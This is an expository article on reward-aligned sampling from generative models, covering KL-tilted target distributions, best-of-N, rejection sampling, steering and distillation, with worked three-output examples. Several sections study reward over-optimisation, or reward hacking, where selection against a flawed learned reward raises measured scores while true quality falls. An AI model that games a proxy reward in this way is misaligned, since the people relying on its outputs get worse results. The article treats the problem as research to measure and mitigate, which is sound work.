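# Reward, fidelity to the base distribution and amortisation in reward-aligned sampling

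## The target distribution and the three quantities

Reward-aligned sampling means drawing outputs from a trained generative model so that they score well on some measure of quality and still look like the model's own outputs. A generative model is a program that produces images, molecules, sentences or other objects at random, with frequencies it learned from data. Its users usually want something more specific than a typical output, such as a molecule that binds to a particular protein or a reply that people prefer. So they write down or train a reward function, which gives every output a number, and try to make high-scoring outputs more common without losing the qualities that made the model good.

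The base distribution p is the distribution of the pretrained model's outputs before alignment. For an output x, p(x) is the probability that the model produces x, or the density at x for continuous objects such as images. A model that takes prompts has a separate p for each prompt, and the formulas below hold for one prompt at a time. The reward of x is r(x), and q is the output distribution of any sampler built to improve on p.

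These models generate in steps. A language model samples one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a distribution that depends on the text so far. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps. A flow model moves noise towards a finished output along a learned velocity field. In all of them, p results from many small steps, while the reward scores only the finished output.

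People want three things from q. Its average reward, E_q[r], should be high. It should stay close to p, which we call fidelity. It should also match its designer's target distribution with a tolerable amount of computation per output. A short identity relates the three.

### The tilted distribution

The usual measure of fidelity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(q||p) is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over outputs x drawn from q, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero only when q and p are the same distribution, and infinite if q can produce an output that p cannot. As Lu (2026) warns in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, KL is asymmetric, so KL(q||p) and KL(p||q) generally differ.

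A designer who wants both reward and fidelity can then maximise

E_q[r] − λ KL(q||p)

where λ, the KL weight, is a positive number: the price, in reward, of one nat of divergence from the base. Without the second term the answer is degenerate. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best q then puts all its probability on the single top-scoring output (or shares it among several that tie). Better search does not help, and neither does a better reward. Even if r captured human preferences exactly, nobody would want a language model that could write only one sentence.

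With the penalty in place, the maximiser is the tilted distribution

p*(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/λ) / Z, where Z = E_p[exp(r/λ)].

Z is the average of exp(r/λ) under the base, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes a few lines. Taking logarithms of the definition gives log p*(x) = log p(x) + r(x)/λ − log Z. Subtract this from log q(x) and average over q:

KL(q||p*) = KL(q||p) − E_q[r]/λ + log Z.

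Multiply by λ and rearrange:

E_q[r] − λ KL(q||p) = λ log Z − λ KL(q||p*).

Only the last term on the right-hand side depends on q. It can never raise the value, because a KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q = p*. So p* is the unique maximiser, and the maximum value is λ log Z. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) give the same argument in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* and call the result standard; the argument requires only that Z be finite. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats it for whole trajectories of an agent's states, changing only what x stands for.

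Tilting reweights the outputs that the base already produces. If one output scores λ higher than another, the tilt multiplies its odds against the other by e, about 2.7. An output that the base never produces keeps probability zero, however high its score. This reweighting results from the KL penalty. With a Wasserstein penalty, which increases with how far outputs move, the optimal q shifts outputs instead of reweighting them.

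Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, in which the base is the prior, exp(r/λ) acts as the evidence, and p* is the posterior. Training a model with a KL penalty, the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback, is then variational inference, a search among the distributions a network can represent for the one nearest the posterior. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that λ controls the strength of the update. A large λ means a modest revision of the prior, while a very small λ amounts to treating the reward as close to absolute truth. The Bayesian view is useful in practice because it separates two ways to fail. A designer may choose the wrong target, because r does not express what people want, or choose a good target but build a sampler that doesn't match it.

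Korbak and colleagues write β for the λ used here. This formula divides the reward by λ, but other papers multiply the reward by a constant. Some of them, including *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026), also call that constant λ, so a large λ in those papers corresponds to a small λ here.

### Three outputs, worked through

Suppose a model has three possible outputs, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. At λ = 1, the tilt multiplies the probabilities by 1, e and e², which gives 0.7, 0.544 and 0.739. These sum to Z = 1.983, and dividing by Z gives p* = (0.353, 0.274, 0.373). The tilt therefore raises the probability of the highest-reward output from 0.1 to 0.373.

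| KL weight λ | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Average reward | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (the base itself) | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.253 | 0.209 | 0.671 | 0.072 |
| 1 | 0.353 | 0.274 | 0.373 | 1.020 | 0.335 |
| 0.5 | 0.092 | 0.193 | 0.715 | 1.623 | 1.213 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.303 |

The last two columns trace the reward-fidelity frontier. No distribution can have the same KL from the base as one of these tilts and a higher average reward, since its objective would then exceed the maximum, λ log Z. Each λ gives a point on this curve, where a small increase in KL raises the average reward by about λ times as much. The gain in reward per nat therefore shrinks as λ falls. Going from λ = 2 to λ = 1 adds 0.349 of reward for 0.263 nats, while the last stretch of the table adds 0.377 for more than one nat.

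The identity also gives the size of the gain. Applying it to both the base and p*, then subtracting, shows that the tilt's average reward exceeds the base's by λ times the sum of KL(p*||p) and KL(p||p*). In the example that is 0.335 + 0.284 = 0.619, which matches the rise from 0.400 to 1.020 up to rounding. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove this for language models and then rewrite the gain as a covariance under the base model, which lets anyone estimate it from the base model's outputs before training. In their tests the estimate usually settled with fewer than a thousand outputs per query, though more slowly when λ was small.

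At λ = 1 the highest possible objective value is log Z = 0.684, which p* reaches with a reward of 1.020 minus a divergence of 0.335. A sampler that leaves the base unchanged has a reward of 0.4 and no divergence, so it falls 0.284 short. A sampler that always gives the third output has the highest possible reward, 2, but its divergence is 2.303 nats, so it falls 0.987 short. By the identity, each shortfall equals λ KL(q||p*), where KL(q||p*) is the sampler's approximation error.

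Change λ and the ranking can turn over. At λ = 0.5 the untouched base falls 0.617 short and the single-output sampler only 0.168. Neither sampler has changed, so asking which is the better one has no answer until somebody names the λ that they were aiming at. Papers that compare methods by reward alone leave this out. The identity, solved for reward, shows what they miss:

E_q[r] = λ log Z + λ KL(q||p) − λ KL(q||p*).

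A method can raise its reward by matching the target distribution more accurately or just by drifting further from the base distribution, and we cannot tell which from the reward alone.

The identity allows methods to be compared by what they give up, but it does not prove that they must give anything up. A sampler that drew from p* exactly and with little compute would be consistent with everything above. The reasons methods have to make trade-offs are mostly computational.

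Approximation error in this direction can also be close to zero when a sampler has lost rare kinds of output. Losing whole kinds of output that the target contains is called mode collapse. If a sampler never gives output 1, which holds 35% of the target, and keeps the other two outputs in the right proportion, KL(q||p*) is −log(1 − 0.353), or 0.436 nats. For a lost kind of output that holds 1% of the target, the same formula gives 0.01 nats. KL(p*||q) would be infinite in both cases.

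### Paying once or paying every time

Knowing the formula for p* is not enough to draw samples from it. For a real model, Z is an average over every image or text the model could produce, which is too many to list. Samplers avoid this problem in two broad ways, which differ in when they do the computation.

Amortisation means paying once, in training, so that each later output is cheap. The designer trains a network until its own output distribution is close to p* and then uses it like any other model. The error of a trained sampler of this kind has two sources, which Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, separated for a related problem. Let Q be the family of distributions that the network's output format allows, and let q† be the member of Q closest to p* for the prompt at hand. Then

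KL(q||p*) = KL(q†||p*) + [KL(q||p*) − KL(q†||p*)].

The first term is the approximation gap, which arises because the family is too small to contain p*. The term in brackets is the amortisation gap. It arises because the same network is used for all prompts and does not produce the best member of the family for each one.

Either gap can occur alone in the three-output model. If the family holds only samplers that always give the same output, its best member at λ = 1 always gives the third, and all of the 0.987 is approximation gap. To isolate the other gap, we can add a second prompt with the same base but the rewards reversed to 2, 1, 0. The family now contains every distribution, but the network cannot distinguish the two prompts. The distribution with the lowest average error over both prompts is then the base itself, because the two rewards average to the same value for every output.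 Its error is 0.284 nats on the first target and 0.161 on the second, all of it amortisation gap.

Cremer and colleagues measured both gaps in variational autoencoders, which use a trained network to estimate the distribution of the hidden variables behind each image. With a simple Gaussian family, the approximation gap was 1.43 nats and the amortisation gap 1.34 nats on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. On a reduced version of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the gaps were 14.75 and 37.47 nats. A richer family cut the approximation gap on the photographs to 1.60 nats but left an amortisation gap of 42.12 nats. Their targets were not reward-tilted distributions and their networks were tiny by present standards, so the sizes of these gaps do not carry over to reward-aligned sampling. It probably still holds, though, that a more expressive family need not repair a network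 that fits each case badly.

More recent work on reward alignment amortises to avoid slow inference. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, report that searching for a good starting noise separately for every image can take more than ten minutes per image. They instead train a small network once to predict a better starting noise, and recover what they call a substantial portion of the search's gain in a single pass. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference*, also amortise for speed. They can move a batch of outputs towards p* by repeated small corrections, but doing this at inference would slow down a generator whose main advantage is needing only one or a few steps, so they train the corrections into the generator.

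A sampler can also skip amortisation and do the extra computation at inference, for each output. The simplest example is a filter that only requires a text to contain no curse words. The reward is 0 for clean texts and minus infinity for the rest, so p* is the base distribution restricted to clean texts. Drawing from the base and discarding texts with curse words samples p* exactly. This requires no further training and leaves no gap of either kind, but each output needs more draws on average as clean texts get rarer. Methods that change the sampling procedure at inference while keeping the base model fixed are called steering.

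### The look-ahead function

Steering a model that works in steps means deciding, half-way through, which way to go, and here the reward is of little direct use. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) puts the difficulty simply for images: reward models score clean pictures, and a half-denoised picture is not one. What the sampler needs is a forecast. The right forecast is the look-ahead function

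h_t(x) = E[exp(r(final output)/λ), given partial output x at time t],

where the average runs over all the ways in which the base model could finish from x. At the end of generation h equals exp(r/λ). Before the first step it equals Z. In between, the value at x is the average of the values one step later, weighted by the base model's own step probabilities.

Exact steering multiplies the probability of each next step by h at the state it leads to and divides by h at the current state. Over a whole run, the intermediate factors cancel, leaving exp(r/λ)/Z, which is the tilt. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025) writes the same rule in terms of λ log h_t, which it calls the soft value function, and *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) uses the step-by-step averaging rule to characterise the optimal policy.

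The three-output model shows what happens without the forecast. Suppose it writes two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.7 or B with probability 0.3. A leads to output 1, while B leads to output 2 with probability 2/3 and output 3 with probability 1/3. At λ = 1, h is 1 after A and (2/3)e + (1/3)e², or 4.275, after B. Exact steering therefore raises the chance of B from 0.3 to 0.3 × 4.275/1.983 = 0.647, then chooses output 2 with probability 0.424 and output 3 with probability 0.576. This gives p* again. A sampler with no look-ahead, which applies the reward correctly but only at the second token, gives (0.7, 0.127, 0.173). Its shortfall is 0.249, only slightly below the base model's 0.284, because the first token matters most and the sampler leaves the chance of B at 0.3.

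The forecast must also be the average of the exponential, not the exponential of the average reward. The average reward after B is 4/3, and exp(4/3) is 3.79, well below the correct value of 4.275. A sampler that used 3.79 would choose B less often than it should. The error grows as λ shrinks, because the exponential then gives more weight to rare endings with high rewards.

For diffusion and flow models, the steps are small and continuous, so instead of multiplying by h, exact guidance adds a term proportional to the gradient of log h_t to the model's motion. Dandapanthula and Boffi state that this requires the final output to be independent of the starting noise, which a suitable noise schedule ensures. Otherwise, the sampler would have to tilt the starting noise as well. They also say that the subject is hard because h_t is intractable in general. Computing it exactly would mean averaging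 over every way to finish, at every step. Practical methods use an estimate instead, and *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) notes that such estimates need not obey the averaging rule from one step to the next. When they do not, the factors no longer cancel, and the sampler drifts towards some distribution other than p*.

Some of these methods penalise the KL divergence between distributions over whole trajectories instead of over final outputs. The trajectory KL is at least as large as the output KL, because discarding the intermediate steps cannot increase a KL divergence (Lu uses this rule, the data processing inequality, throughout). The two are equal at the exact tilt, because the tilted and base trajectory distributions differ only by a factor that depends on the final output.

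### Why fidelity is worth paying for

Even if r were exactly what people wanted, fidelity would still be worthwhile because it helps preserve variety and the base model's general abilities, for which Monteiro Paes and colleagues treat KL as a stand-in. Fidelity is much more valuable when r is a network trained on a finite number of human judgments, as it usually is.

In the earlier example with three outputs, if the reward model wrongly scores output 3 at 2 when its true reward is 0, only output 2 has any value, and the true average reward equals the probability of output 2. This average is 0.200 under the base distribution. It rises to 0.253 at λ = 2 and 0.274 at λ = 1, then falls to 0.193 at λ = 0.5, which is worse than the base, and approaches zero as λ does. The measured average reward keeps rising as λ decreases. This is reward over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, which means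 raising the measured reward beyond the point where doing so improves the outputs. Every sampler in this series draws exactly from its tilted distribution, with zero approximation error, so over-optimisation can happen even when the sampler is accurate.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) established the standard way to show reward overoptimization. It trained models on an imperfect copy of a trusted "gold" reward and plotted the gold reward against KL divergence from the starting model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the gold reward as rising at first like the square root of the divergence and falling beyond some point, and argues that this point must depend on how many human comparisons were used to train the reward model. The right amount of fidelity to the base distribution therefore depends partly on the reward model's training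 data.

A small λ is dangerous because it magnifies errors in the learned reward, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain. Let N(x) be the error, meaning the learned reward minus the true one. The tilt by the learned reward equals the tilt by the true reward multiplied by exp(N(x)/λ) and rescaled. Dividing by a small λ enlarges the errors, and the exponential magnifies them further. There is little reason to expect the errors to be small everywhere. Reward models usually learn which of two outputs people prefer but not by how much, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue that N can grow without bound even when the training loss is as low as it can go.

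A KL penalty gives only limited protection against this. Suppose the base model produces a flaw once in a million outputs, and the reward model scores flawed outputs at 20 and everything else at 0. At λ = 1, the flawed outputs have a total weight of e²⁰ divided by a million, about 485, against about 1 for all other outputs combined, so the tilted distribution consists almost entirely of flawed outputs. Roughly, a reward error of size N dominates once N/λ exceeds the logarithm of one over the flaw's base probability, which is 13.8 here. This threshold grows only logarithmically as the flaw becomes rarer, and a reward model's error can be large enough to exceed it.

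## Best-of-N and rejection sampling

Rejection sampling can sample exactly from the tilted distribution without training or a look-ahead function. It draws a finished output x from the base and accepts it with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/λ), where r_max is the highest possible reward. If it rejects x, it draws again. The chance of drawing x and then accepting it is p(x) exp(r(x)/λ) times a constant, so the accepted outputs follow p*. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, call this a folklore result and note that λ is often small in practice, so the sampler accepts very few outputs.

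The average acceptance rate is Z exp(−r_max/λ), so each output takes exp(r_max/λ)/Z draws on average. In the three-output model that is 3.7 draws at λ = 1, 7.1 at λ = 0.5 and 9.6 at λ = 0.25. The average never exceeds 10, because the best output has probability 0.1 and is always accepted when drawn. A language model has no comparably low limit, since its best response may be too improbable to be drawn in practice. With the earlier flaw, which appears once in a million outputs and scores 20, rejection sampling at λ = 1 needs about a million draws per output.

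The designer also has to know r_max. If the guess is too low, the tilt stops increasing above that score, because no acceptance probability can exceed one. If the guess is too high by Δ, the average number of draws is multiplied by exp(Δ/λ). With λ = 0.25, guessing 3 when r_max is 2 raises the average from 9.6 draws to about 525.

### What best-of-N samples from

Best-of-N fixes the cost in advance. It draws N outputs from the base, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. To find its output distribution, let F(x) be the probability that a base draw scores no higher than x, and G(x) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Assume for now that no two different outputs tie. The winner scores no higher than x exactly when all N draws score no higher than x, which happens with probability F(x)^N. Therefore

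q(x) = F(x)^N − G(x)^N.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) factors the best-of-N distribution into p(x) F(x)^(N−1) times a correction between 1 and N. Best-of-N therefore makes an output at most N times as likely as it is under the base distribution. This limit can make an inexact sampler safer than an exact one when the reward is wrong. Best-of-100 returns the one-in-a-million flaw at most once in ten thousand outputs, whereas the exact tilt returned it almost every time.

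For long texts, each of which is very improbable, the correction is close to N and q(x) is about N p(x) F(x)^(N−1). This has the form of a tilted distribution, with log F(x) as the reward and 1/(N−1) as the KL weight. Best-of-N therefore tilts the base by the logarithm of an output's rank rather than by its score. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) also relates best-of-N to a tilt by the original reward, under assumptions it describes as strong, and finds that the implied λ falls only about as fast as 1/√(log N).

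The distance from the base has a simple bound:

KL(q||p) ≤ log N − (N−1)/N.

This follows from giving each draw a random tie-breaker, which makes its rank u uniform between 0 and 1 under the base. The largest of N ranks has density N u^(N−1), under which log u averages −1/N. The KL divergence between the winner's rank and a uniform rank is therefore log N + (N−1)(−1/N), which is the right-hand side. Discarding the tie-breaker to leave only the output cannot increase the divergence. According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), earlier papers gave this formula as the exact value before later proofs showed that it is only an upper bound.

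In the three-output model, best-of-N returns outputs 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.7^N, 0.9^N − 0.7^N and 1 − 0.9^N. The shortfall in the table is how far the objective falls below its best value at λ = 1. For the last column, we again assume that the reward model is wrong about output 3, which is really worth 0.

| N | Average reward | KL from base (nats) | Bound on KL | Shortfall at λ = 1 | True reward if output 3 is worth 0 |
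|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 | 0.284 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.700 | 0.098 | 0.193 | 0.082 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.928 | 0.279 | 0.432 | 0.036 | 0.386 |
| 4 | 1.104 | 0.473 | 0.636 | 0.053 | 0.416 |
| 5 | 1.241 | 0.653 | 0.809 | 0.096 | 0.422 |
| 10 | 1.623 | 1.281 | 1.403 | 0.342 | 0.320 |
| 20 | 1.878 | 1.842 | 2.046 | 0.649 | 0.121 |

The shortfall is smallest at N = 3 and then grows towards 0.987, the value for a sampler that always gives output 3. It is never zero. Because the rewards are evenly spaced, a tilt must multiply the odds of output 2 against output 1 and the odds of output 3 against output 2 by the same factor. Best-of-2 multiplies them by 2.29 and 1.19, because it uses only the order of the rewards and not their spacing.

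The loss can still be small when we compare best-of-N with the exact tilt that has the same average reward. Best-of-10 and the exact tilt at λ = 0.5 both have an average reward of 1.623, and their KL divergences from the base distribution are 1.281 and 1.213 nats. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found something similar in real language models. They computed the highest possible reward for each KL on a safety dataset and a summarisation dataset. Best-of-N came close to that limit, while models trained with PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning algorithms, stayed well below it.

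Length is a harder problem. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* studies outputs made of many independent symbols whose rewards add up, and argues that selecting among whole blocks gets inefficient as the blocks grow. For a string of 100 independent outputs from the three-output model, with their rewards added up, the tilt at λ = 1 has a KL of 33.5 nats from the base. By the bound above, best-of-N would need at least about 10^15 draws of the whole string to match the tilt's average reward, and rejection sampling would need about 10^57. Rejection sampling on each symbol separately would take 370 symbol draws in all. Text is not a string of independent symbols, and nobody can score its pieces this neatly, but the comparison shows why methods that resample during generation or add guidance to best-of-N are appealing.

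### Softer selection

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* changes only the last step. After drawing n outputs, the sampler picks output i with probability proportional to exp(r_i/λ) instead of always taking the top one. As λ approaches zero this becomes ordinary best-of-n, and for a fixed λ it converges to p* as n grows. The paper proves that

KL(p*||q) ≤ log(1 + C²/n),

where C is the standard deviation of exp(r/λ) under the base divided by its mean. The bound therefore shrinks like 1/n. The divergence here runs from the target to the sampler, the reverse of the approximation error, so it does penalise lost kinds of output.

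In the three-output model at λ = 1, the soft version has a larger shortfall than ordinary best-of-N with two draws (0.138 against 0.082), because it sometimes selects an output other than the best one drawn. With four draws the two are almost equal, at 0.052 for the soft version and 0.053 for the ordinary one. With more draws, the soft version's shortfall shrinks towards zero and the ordinary version's grows. The proved bound is loose here, since at n = 4 it is 0.212 nats and the actual divergence is 0.055.

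When λ is small, the method again needs many draws. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's bound on the divergence becomes sinh²(1/(2λ))/n, so at λ = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 nats takes about 55,000 draws.

Best-of-Poisson approximates the tilt by randomising the number of draws. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) take one draw plus a Poisson-distributed number of others with mean μ, and return the one with the highest reward. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 under the base, the returned draw's reward x has density (1 + μx) exp(μ(x − 1)). The exponential is exactly a tilt with λ = 1/μ, and the factor 1 + μx varies slowly. In their numerical comparison, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base was at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the exact tilt with the same average reward.

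That figure depends on the rewards being uniform. Khalaf and colleagues argue that assuming this loses little generality, because anyone can replace a score by its percentile. But doing so changes the target to a tilt by percentile. The rewards in the three-output example are far from uniform, and the best μ there, about 2.5, leaves a shortfall of 0.024. That is better than best-of-3 with similar compute, but still well short of exact.

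### When stronger selection makes outputs worse

In the last column of the table, the true reward rises to 0.422 at N = 5 but has fallen below the base's 0.200 by N = 16, while the measured reward keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same pattern for both best-of-N and reinforcement learning in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They fitted the early gain with the square root of the KL, but according to Monteiro Paes and colleagues, this is only an upper bound on the gain and requires assumptions about the reward's tails.

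In the table, best-of-5 gets a true reward of 0.422, while no tilt of this base by the faulty reward, at any λ, gets above 0.274. Best-of-N does better here because its distribution differs from the tilted one, moving probability from output 1 to output 2 much faster than from output 2 to output 3. With a different error in the reward, the comparison could go the other way.

Khalaf and colleagues tried to prove that the average true reward must rise and then fall as selection by a proxy (the learned reward used to choose samples) gets stronger. Under their theorem, the average true reward changes direction at most once, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise (which they call reward grokking). The theorem covers families of samplers, including best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson, in which stronger selection always shifts probability towards higher proxy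 scores.

They state this result for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. For example, if an output at proxy percentile u has true reward 26u − 38u⁵ + 33u³⁰, best-of-N averages 7.7, 8.5, 6.6 and 11.6 at N = 1, 2, 10 and 50, so the average changes direction twice. The result does hold when the true reward, plotted against the proxy percentile, changes direction at most once, because such a curve crosses any fixed level at most twice and averaging over these samplers cannot add crossings. This restricted version still covers the case people worry about, in which higher scores mean better outputs until near the top, but not a reward model whose errors appear and disappear along the scale.

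If average true reward has a single peak as selection gets stronger, a designer can look for it with HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues. HedgeTune takes a set of outputs with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles u, and solves for the selection strength at which the average true reward stops rising. For best-of-N, this is the N at which the average of r_true(u) × (1/N + log u) over the selected outputs is zero. For the soft version, it is the λ at which true reward and proxy percentile are uncorrelated among the selected outputs. The true scores must be collected at least once, perhaps from a stronger and more expensive judge.

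They tested this on 60,000 responses to a single prompt from a 1.4-billion-parameter language model, using a proxy reward that they reversed at the top of its range. When the reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, tuned soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from roughly n = 50 onwards. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger gold model, with a quarter of the labels corrupted in some runs. They then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Tuning found the setting with the highest gold reward when reward hacking appeared, and the best setting was to sample from the base model without selection when a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout. Because the gold reward was also a learned model, the tests show that tuning works as measured by a known reward model,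 but not that this model is accurate.

How serious the problem is depends partly on how success is measured. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, discuss an earlier analysis by Huang and colleagues, which assumed that the reward model's mean squared error is small and judged samplers by average true reward. Under those conditions, best-of-N is suboptimal even when tuned, and a more complicated regularised version is optimal. In practice, though, tuned best-of-N mostly did better than that version. Sriraman and Block explain this by judging samplers by win rate, the chance that the chosen output beats a fresh draw from the base, and the reward model by how often it misjudges a pair of typical outputs. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal by these measures.

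Best-of-N still leads to reward hacking when N is too large. Suppose a reward model ranks the worst 1% of outputs highest and orders the rest correctly. It ranks only about 2% of random pairs incorrectly, yet best-of-10 returns one of those outputs about 10% of the time and best-of-100 about 63%. To address this, Sriraman and Block propose a variant that penalises candidates that are too improbable under the base distribution, and prove that its performance does not decay as N grows.

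Other work from 2026 looks for safer settings or better rewards:

- Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, estimate how well each N would do from logged data, without needing the model's probabilities. One of their rules picks the N with the highest lower confidence bound on its improvement over the base, which protects against choosing an N that does harm.
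- Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging n reward models brings the result towards the ideal one at a rate of one over the square root of n, under mild assumptions.
- Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, extend HedgeTune to several models at once and tune a weight for each on a small set of gold scores. A model that is reliably wrong can get a negative weight.

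Averaging helps much less when the models make the same mistakes. In a simplified case with two possible answers and Gaussian scores, Wang and colleagues' formula implies that if the correlation between models is 0.5, averaging any number of them helps no more than averaging two independent ones. Reward models trained on the same comparisons may well be correlated that strongly.

### Distilling best-of-N into a model

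Best-of-N takes N times as much compute per output as a single draw. It must also finish all the candidates before choosing one, so it cannot show a reply while generating it. For that reason, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) rules it out for a live voice system and instead trains the generator on pairs of high- and low-scoring candidates. This is distillation, which trains a model so that one draw from it resembles the winner of N draws from the base. Each output then requires only one draw, but the model's distribution no longer matches best-of-N exactly.

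The obvious method is to collect winners and train on them as ordinary examples. This minimises KL(best-of-N||q), which pushes the model to cover everything that best-of-N might return. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, found that it gave a poor trade-off between reward and KL. They minimise the reverse divergence, KL(q||best-of-N), with reinforcement learning. A simpler lower bound on their objective is

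(N−1) E_q[log F(x)] − KL(q||p),

which is the usual penalised reward with log-rank in place of the score. The training program estimates F for each prompt from a few hundred base outputs, before training begins. N then appears only as a number in the formula, so aiming at best-of-100 costs no more than aiming at best-of-10. In their tests, 250 samples per prompt gave an estimate that a statistical test could not distinguish from one based on 600.

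The third of the early methods, *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024), trains on both the best and worst of N draws. Best-of-N raises the log-probability of the best draw relative to the worst by a known average amount, (N−1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N−1)). The loss trains the model towards this gap and also trains it on the best draws. The paper reports high win rates with little change to other aspects of the text.

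Amini and colleagues compared these methods on GPT-2, a small language model, steered towards positive film reviews. Best-of-N itself was the most effective. By symmetry, its win rate against the base model is N/(N+1), which is 99% at N = 100. They then pooled the trained models and checked which were on the frontier, meaning that no other model had both a better result and a lower KL.

| Method | Share of the frontier, win rate against KL | Share of the frontier, average reward against KL |
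|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-N | 50% | 50% |
| DPO (training directly on preference pairs) | 42% | 10% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

BoNBoN's low score does not fit well with the claims in its own paper. Amini and colleagues ran BoNBoN as a baseline in their own set-up, on one task, so the table is weak evidence against the method.

On summaries of Reddit posts, with N = 100 and a larger reward model as the judge, best-of-N again had the highest win rate and reward at every sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the text is). The distilled model came closest, clearly beating PPO at low temperatures and roughly matching it at high ones. For the one post whose summaries the paper prints, the rewards were 3.08 for the base model, 4.59 for PPO, 6.79 for the distilled model and 9.18 for best-of-N. This is only one example, but the order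 matches the averages. The gap between the last two figures is the reward lost by doing the extra computation once, in training, instead of for every output.

Sessa and colleagues train on a weighted sum of both KL directions, because one alone tends to spread the model too widely and the other to narrow it too much. On a summarisation task with N = 8, the mixture reduced both divergences. They also avoid large N by repeating the process with a small N. Best-of-2 applied to a best-of-2 model is best-of-4 of the original, so ten perfect rounds would give best-of-1,024. Their practical version, J-BOND, needs only one draw from the current model and two from a slowly moving copy of it for each prompt. On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, it achieved higher reward at the same KL than a standard reinforcement learning method did at any of four penalty strengths. Google used J-BOND to train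 the released Gemma 1.1 models.

Repetition removes the need to choose N, but the number of rounds must be chosen instead. Each round moves the model further from the original base, so too many rounds bring back over-optimisation. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes an alternative called inference-aware fine-tuning, which keeps best-of-N in use and trains the base model to make the best of its N draws as good as possible. The model then need not imitate the selection, but every output still requires N draws.

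Distillation is also useful for diffusion models because the probability of a finished image under such a model is hard to compute, which makes a direct penalty on KL(q||p) impractical. Anil and colleagues show that accepting samples by any rule that favours higher rewards is equivalent to maximising some increasing function of the reward with exactly that penalty. Training on the accepted samples therefore moves the model towards the penalised optimum without computing the penalty. The choice of rule can also preserve variety. For molecules, they keep only one copy of each duplicated structure to avoid mode collapse.

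The preferred version trains only the early, noisy steps of generation and leaves the rest to the base model. The final reward is harder to predict from a noisy state, but the distribution at that stage is simpler to learn. On the image generator Stable Diffusion v2, this version improved a score for how well images match their prompts by 8.81% relative to the base model, and it outperformed reinforcement learning methods on the same benchmarks.

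## Fine-tuning that maximises reward

A distilled best-of-N model is trained to imitate a selection rule, but a model can also be trained to increase the reward directly, by generating outputs, scoring them and adjusting the network's weights so that the average reward rises. This is also amortisation. The tuned network is as large as the base model and takes as many steps, so each output takes as much compute as before, whereas a particle sampler has to carry several partial outputs through every step.

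Fidelity suffers because the base model is no longer used once training ends. Only training can keep the fine-tuned model close to the base, and many of the image methods below either have no penalty for moving away from it or have one that controls the outputs only indirectly.

### How the updates work

Policy gradients need only the scores. For a model with output distribution q,

∇E_q[r] = E_q[(r(x) − b) ∇log q(x)]

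where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the network's weights and b is a baseline, such as the average reward. The program draws an output, then makes it more likely if it beat the baseline and less likely if it did not.

A language model can compute log q(x) by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. A diffusion model cannot, because many paths of half-denoised images end in the same picture. DDPO and DPOK, two methods from 2023, got round this by treating each denoising step as an action and using the probability of the path:

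(r(x_0) − b) × Σ_t ∇log q(x_{t−1} | x_t).

Each step adds Gaussian noise to a mean that the network predicts. The update moves that mean towards samples that led to good images and away from those that led to bad ones. DDPO maximised the reward alone, while DPOK added a KL penalty on the path.

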